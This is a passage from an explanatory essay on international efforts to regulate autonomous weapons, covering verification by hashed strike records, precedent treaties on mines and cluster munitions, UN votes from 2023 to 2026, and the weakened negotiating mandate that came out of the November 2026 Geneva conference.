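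The hardest case for the ban is a fenced border zone closed to civilians. South Korea's demilitarised zone is the usual example, and American governments cited it for years to explain why they could not give up landmines. An automatic gun there would rarely shoot a farmer, but it might well shoot a defector. Negotiators could write an exception for such places, but then other governments would ask for exceptions too.

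A ban on targeting people has one advantage for inspectors, because a drone program with "person" on its list of targets is more suspicious than a general capacity for autonomy. But the list shows little by itself, since software also needs to recognise people in order to avoid them.

### Checking software

Inspectors can count missiles and weigh chemicals, but they cannot see the software setting that determines whether a drone waits for an operator's permission. A technician could change that setting minutes after the inspectors left. An army would also refuse to show its targeting software to foreigners, who might learn how to fool it.

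Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who support a ban, suggested a way round part of this in 2013. It would work roughly as follows:

1. For every attack, the army records who ordered it, when, and what the operator saw.
2. A program computes a *hash* of the record, a short string of characters that would change completely if anyone altered a single word. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
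3. The army sends the hash to an international body and keeps the record secret.
4. If another country later makes a plausible accusation, the army shows the record to inspectors, who compute the hash again. *If the two strings match, nobody has changed the record since the attack.*

Inspectors could also check a random sample of records. If 130 of 13,000 strikes were carried out without a human order, a sample of 300 records would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of the 130. Jamming does not rule out such records, because the operator's control station can record the choice of target before the drone loses its link.

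But a matching hash shows only that the record is unchanged, not that it was true. An army could enter an officer's name for an attack that no officer ordered, or leave some attacks unrecorded. Under the scheme, cheating would take more work and require the cooperation of people who might later talk. The scheme could not assure a government that its rival's drones would wait for permission when a war began.

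Arms treaties without inspectors have had mixed results. Countries have largely respected the protocol on blinding lasers, but the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. Autonomous weapons are far more useful to ordinary armies than blinding lasers, so the temptation to cheat would be stronger. Inspection would matter less for a limit that governments would want to observe anyway, such as a drone shutting down after a set time, than for a total ban.

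### A treaty without the main military powers

If Russia and the United States will not accept binding rules, other countries can write a treaty without them, as they did for mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Those treaties are the best evidence of what this would achieve.

The treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions achieved a good deal, even though the United States joined neither. Members of the mine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and legal trade in mines almost stopped. Recorded casualties fell for about 15 years before new wars pushed them up again. The United States hardly used anti-personnel mines for three decades after the 1991 Gulf War, and its last manufacturer of cluster bombs stopped making them in 2016, when orders and political support were shrinking.

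The treaties were less effective when states felt threatened. Russia, which belongs to neither treaty, has used both cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines heavily in Ukraine. The United States began sending Ukraine cluster munitions in July 2023 and approved sending it anti-personnel mines in late 2024. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, and by early 2026 Finland, Poland and all three Baltic states had left the mine treaty because they feared a Russian invasion and thought mines would help stop it.

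An autonomous weapons treaty would face that pressure from the start. Most armies could replace mines, which kill civilians for decades after a war, with other weapons, but drones that need no radio link are becoming more valuable every year, especially to countries near Russia. A treaty that banned these drones outright would probably attract countries that do not need them and lose some that do. A treaty that banned autonomous attacks on people and limited other autonomous weapons by time and place would restrict its members less and might keep more of them.

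Even a treaty that the big powers ignored could affect them. Drones need chips, cameras and motors from many countries, and members could refuse to export parts for banned weapons. An American commander working with allies that had joined would need to know which American drones their troops could lawfully support. But cheap commercial parts, such as the roughly $100 computers in Russian drones, are hard to control. Such a treaty would be worth having mainly for its effect on its own members and on the weapon's reputation, and its supporters should probably not promise more.

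### The draft text and the later votes

From 2024 the experts worked on a single document, the "rolling text". Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, compiled it from governments' proposals and revised it after each session. The experts met for ten days a year. The convention's members also held a separate annual meeting, which lasted 31 minutes in 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

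Support for turning the text into a treaty grew. In September 2025, 42 states delivered a joint statement, a highlight of the session described in Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the text.

The General Assembly meanwhile voted every year. The first vote comes in its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member:

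| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Who voted against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Russia, the United States and three others |
| October 29, 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United States |

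The 2024 resolution led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025, open to countries outside the CCW. The United States voted yes in 2023 and 2024 but no in 2025. By then a new administration had taken office, and the resolution, which in 2023 had requested a report, looked ahead to negotiations. CISS's *Will States Be Able to Regulate Autonomous Weapons*, an assessment from Pakistan, treats the 156 votes in 2025 as support for the rolling text.

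The 2026 resolution called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", as Løvold quotes it. An instrument need not be binding, so the 163 states that voted for the resolution did not necessarily support a treaty. A better measure of support for a treaty is the count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published halfway through the November conference. However, according to the legal news site Jurist, that count includes states that were only open to negotiating a binding instrument.

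On September 4, 2026, the experts adopted their final report by consensus. In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting the following week that they had agreed on a description of the weapons, a requirement for control and human judgment, measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and responsibility and accountability. He called this "a monumental result". His list did not include a ban on targeting people. The Austrian delegate was less satisfied, saying that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Britain and China welcomed the report and asked for a next step that everyone could accept.

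The experts recommended that the review conference in November endorse their elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue.

### Five days in Geneva

Governments came to the conference with different timetables for negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the responsible committee, had proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. The United States suggested taking five years. Before the conference, 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

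The conference opened on Monday, November 16, with Russia blocking the agenda. The decisive sessions were closed, and the most detailed account of them comes from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a newsletter published by a group that campaigns for a treaty. It shows the mandate shrinking as the week went on:

| When | What the experts would be asked to do |
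|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate", a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments", with the choice left open |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that would presumably be a protocol, then one with binding and non-binding elements |
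| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Russia reportedly refused to accept the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Løvold also blames the United States. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) reports that diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering while the American delegates looked for a text everyone could accept. Both accounts could be accurate. By Saturday morning the draft already left room for the voluntary norms that the United States preferred, so the Americans had less reason to keep objecting.

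The positions of some allies are less clear. The same Guardian report lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that favoured a non-binding agreement, although France and Germany had signed the October call for a negotiating mandate. Perhaps those two wanted negotiations without committing themselves to a binding result. China expressed support for a new protocol or willingness to accept one, which would constrain it little if the protocol used a narrow definition.

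### What the mandate asks for

The conference adopted the mandate shortly before 5 a.m. on November 21. Under it, the Group of Governmental Experts has 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapon systems. According to Jurist, the group is also to recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and the members will decide once the drafting is finished. If the sessions follow Schialer's proposal, the experts will have 15 days in 2027, 50 percent more than in recent years.

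The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the talks, called the outcome a "significant step forward" (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). The ICRC regretted the failure to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, acknowledged that the glass could look half full or half empty (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Guterres and Spoljaric had asked for a finished treaty by the end of 2026, which the talks failed to deliver.

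The loss of the word "negotiate" may matter less than the campaigners fear. In 2019 the General Assembly passed a resolution, sponsored by Russia itself, that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the result was a binding treaty. The CCW's own 2003 protocol on unexploded munitions began with a mandate for "an instrument" of unspecified legal force. Losing "prohibitions and restrictions" seems more serious, because a government that wants only to restate existing law can now argue that the experts have no instruction to go beyond it.

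The veto will still be there in 2028. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch told the Guardian that governments can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. Governments negotiated the mine and cluster munitions treaties that quickly, but they did not have to wait for the countries that refused. The treaty's supporters could again negotiate without those that refuse, or ask the General Assembly to start negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. The possibility of negotiating elsewhere still gives supporters some leverage, since Russia and the United States would have less influence over the text.

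### Software that only advises

None of this would regulate most of the software that armed forces used in Gaza and Iran. The experts' description covers only weapons that engage targets without human intervention, and people approved the strikes that Lavender and Maven recommended, however brief their review. As with the Pentagon's directive, an army could exempt a weapon from the treaty by adding an officer to approve each attack. A requirement of "control and human judgment" could in principle apply to that officer's decisions, but only if the rules already covered the system.

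Governments have dealt with advisory software separately and less strictly, through the REAIM summits, the American declaration of 2023 and statements by American and Chinese leaders. At the UN, the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored a resolution on AI in the military domain, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2. Its sponsors meant it to cover military uses beyond autonomous weapons, most obviously decision support. The resolution affirmed that international law applies to such systems throughout their life cycle and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. A second resolution in 2025 called for informal exchanges in Geneva during 2026. Mexico led another resolution that year on the risks of putting AI into the command systems of nuclear weapons, which passed despite opposition from the United States and Russia.

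General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding. No government has yet proposed a mandate to draft rules on how long an analyst must look at a recommended target or what evidence the analyst must see.
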